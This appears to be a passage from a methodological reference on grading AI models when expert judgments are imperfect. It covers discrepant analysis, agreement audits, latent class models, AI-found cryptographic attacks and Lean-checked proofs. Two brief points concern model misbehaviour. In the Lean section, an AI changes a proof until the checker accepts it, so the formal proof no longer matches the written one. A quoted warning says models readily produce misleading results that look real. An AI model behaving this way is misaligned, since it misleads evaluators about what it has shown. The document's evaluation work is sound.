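Laboratory scientists call this practice *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They run a new test and an established one on the same samples, then use a third test to settle the disagreements. The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have a disease. The two tests agree on 211 patients but are both wrong on 7 of them. The new test is right on 8 of the 9 disagreements. If the laboratory changes the established test's results to match the third test, apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%.

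The effect on *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients that the test detects, is much larger. The new test detected 44 of the 51 sick patients, or 86%. In the altered table, it seems to have detected 45 of 46, or 98%, because the six sick patients that both tests missed now count as healthy. The FDA points out that this procedure can only raise agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse.

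Adjudicating the disagreements shows only the difference between the two tests' error counts. The new test was right on 8 of the disagreements and the established test on 1, so the new test made 7 fewer errors on these patients. The disagreements alone can't show whether the new test made 1 error and the established test 8, or 8 and 15, which were the actual totals.

*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is, and Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method "biased" and "unscientific". Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, add that discrepant analysis is not always worse than leaving the disagreements unresolved. In the hundred-case example near the start of this reference, for instance, the model was right on 80 cases and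 matched the expert on 73. Adjudicating the disagreements would raise its score to 83, which is too high but closer to the correct 80 than 73 is.

Laboratories still resolve disagreements between tests in different ways. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers settled them by a two-out-of-three vote and then scored the new test against the outcome, even though the new test's own result was one of the three votes. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles the problem better. A third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 disagreements and with the established one on 31, and the researchers reported those numbers without using them to change any result. Evaluators of AI systems make the same mistake as the first study when they send only the disagreements to senior specialists, as in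 the study of lung clots described earlier.

### Auditing the agreements

The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreements too. If the two assessors agree on *A* cases and the adjudicator finds *w* wrong answers in a sample of *n* of them, then

model's errors ≈ errors found among the disagreements + *A* × *w* / *n*

In the example, a random sample of 200 agreements would contain five or six shared errors. If the adjudicator finds five, the estimate is 24 + 952 × 5/200, or 48 errors, for an accuracy of 95.2% with a standard error of about one percentage point. If the adjudicator finds none, up to about 1.5% of the agreements, or 14 cases, could still be wrong.

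Sampling separately from each combination of the two results can reduce the number of cases an adjudicator must check. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example with 3,000 samples, in which a new test detects 90% of the cases that are positive on an imperfect established test. They apply a perfect third test to 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results, and estimate that the new test actually detects 95.6% of sick patients. Those 800 checks give an estimate as precise as about 1,450 checks on samples chosen without regard to the first two tests.

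However, auditing agreements with an imperfect adjudicator can make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the adjudicator is wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the model and the expert. In checking all 952 agreements, they would catch 23 of the 26 shared errors but also reject about 93 right answers. With the 24 errors found among the disagreements, the model would appear to have made 140 errors, for an accuracy of 86%. This is why the FDA requires the third test to be a *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing the truth.

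If no such standard exists, the evaluator can have a second adjudicator check every agreement that the first one rejects. Suppose the second is also wrong on 10% of cases, and an answer counts as wrong only if both reject it. Together they catch 21 of the shared errors and reject only 9 right answers, which gives an estimated accuracy of 94.6%. This works only if the two adjudicators rarely make the same mistakes. They should also receive agreements and disagreements mixed together, because they may be reluctant to contradict two assessors who they know have agreed.

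### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Statistical methods called *latent class models* don't need an adjudicator. They treat the truth as unknown and estimate each assessor's error rate from the pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version for human raters in 1979. Their method first treats the majority's answer to each question as correct and calculates how often each assessor departs from it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to assessors who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

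A case with three assessors and yes-or-no questions shows how this is possible. Assume that their errors are independent and equally common in both directions. Let *s* be an assessor's skill, defined as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let *c₁₂* be twice the agreement rate between assessors 1 and 2, minus 1. Independence means that *c₁₂* = *s₁s₂*, and the same holds for the other pairs, so

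*s₁* = √(*c₁₂* · *c₁₃* / *c₂₃*)

If every pair agrees on 82% of questions, each *c* is 0.64 and each *s* is 0.8, so all three assessors are 90% accurate. Two assessors are not enough to work out accuracy, because 82% agreement could mean that both are 90% accurate or that one is perfect and the other is right 82% of the time.

The method fails when some of the assessors share errors. Suppose two models and an expert are each right 90% of the time. The expert's errors are independent, but the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, so the models agree with each other on 92.8% of questions and with the expert on 82%. The formula gives:

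| Assessor | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 96.3% |
| Second model | 90% | 96.3% |
| Expert | 90% | 84.6% |

The calculation counts the models' agreement as evidence of skill, so it attributes most of the disagreements to expert error. In 1,000 cases, the expert contradicts both models on 144 and is right on 58 of those (40%), but the fitted statistical model gives the expert less than a 1% chance of being right on any one of them. If half of the right answers are "yes", the mistaken accuracy estimates also reproduce the pattern of answers exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

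Hawkins and colleagues call the assumption of independent errors "highly questionable" in most cases. Newer versions allow for correlated errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. An evaluator who uses these methods on AI systems should also include cases with known outcomes, which provide some evidence about shared errors.

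### When a model finds what experts missed

Deciding who was right becomes harder when the model is better than the available experts. HAWK is a method for digitally signing messages, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. For its smallest version, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

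An evaluator who used the reviewers' assessment as the reference answer would have marked the model wrong. But the disagreement could be settled by running the attack instead of weighing opinions, since it takes only a few hours from start to finish on a weakened version of HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledges the weakness, although some of HAWK's designers work there.

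Running an attack can prove that a system is weaker than experts thought, but it cannot prove that the system has no weaknesses. If a model had reported that HAWK was secure and an expert had doubted it, the evaluator would have had no equivalent test to confirm the model's claim.

Anthropic's second result was much harder to verify. The model found a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, which is too many to run, so people have to check the argument instead. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

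### What experts add to a checked proof

Mathematicians can check a proof formally, without running anything for years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

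When Lean accepts a proof, experts still have to check what it proves. Xena gives the example of a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of something weaker than the theorem.

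Of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists further checks, including whether the code compiles and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

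A Lean proof also doesn't confirm the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. Evaluators can rely on a Lean proof to tell them whether a theorem is true once experts have confirmed that it states the theorem correctly, but to grade the model's written reasoning they still need someone to read it.

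DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and that a flood of unread manuscripts uses up the attention this requires. This is a good argument about understanding but a less convincing one about correctness, since a checked proof of the right statement is correct even if nobody has understood it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

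Their concern about attention applies most directly to the roughly 400 manuscripts released without Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a careful expert reading could easily take longer. The three withdrawals reflect only the errors found in a day, so there may be more. Experts could estimate the error rate by reading a random sample. If they read 40 of these papers and found no errors, up to about 7% of the rest could still be faulty. Papers that rely on the same construction should count as one case, because a single mistake can invalidate all of them.

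### Can experts judge answers they could not have produced?

The HAWK result suggests that experts can sometimes check an answer they did not find themselves. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools. Specialists could therefore follow it once they saw it, even though none had found it.

The AES result is the harder example because the researchers had to judge an argument instead of running a program. They were not experts in cryptography, and Anthropic reports that they spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the result and write the paper. This shows that people can become confident in work beyond their own ability, but not how often such confidence is justified, because nobody gave the researchers false attacks to see whether they would reject them.

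Other evidence is less encouraging. In the UQ study of unsolved questions, people could not check many of the answers that passed the main automated screening. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* also warns that models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. If a reviewer finds no fault in such a result, that is only weak support for it. Writing out full solutions exposed mistakes at the Leipzig workshop, so it may help to have reviewers reconstruct an argument instead of just reading it.

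An evaluator can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose reviewers receive a set of manuscripts with 20 planted errors, such as a reversed sign or a missing condition, and find 12. They also find 3 errors that nobody planted. If they catch real errors at the same 60% rate, the manuscripts contained about 5 real errors, so about 2 remain. Real errors are probably harder to spot than planted ones, in which case more than 2 remain.

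### When there is neither a proof nor an outcome

There will never be a decisive check for many questions, such as whether a legal strategy was wise or whether a history essay gives the right weight to its causes. If a model often disagrees with experts on such questions, it may be worse or better than they are. The FDA notes that, for diagnostic tests, no statistical method can determine which is the case. It recommends reporting the result as agreement and avoiding terms such as "sensitivity", which imply that the truth is known.

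Experts can still set a standard that depends less on their reaction to a particular answer. The FDA suggests that a panel define its criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects the first sample. For a legal strategy, lawyers could decide in advance which risks a sound plan must address. Even when experts can't check a whole answer, they may be able to check parts of it, such as whether a cited case exists or a damages calculation adds up. They can reject an answer that fails such a check without being able to write a better one.

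If the facts hold up and the experts still prefer a different answer, the evaluator can show a new group of experts the model's argument and the best objection to it, without naming the source of either. If most of them change their minds and can explain why, the original experts may have overlooked something. A control group that reads an equally polished argument for a conclusion known to be wrong would show how much of the effect comes from persuasive writing alone. If the new group remains divided, the evaluator should record the question as "cannot be decided" and report how many questions ended that way.
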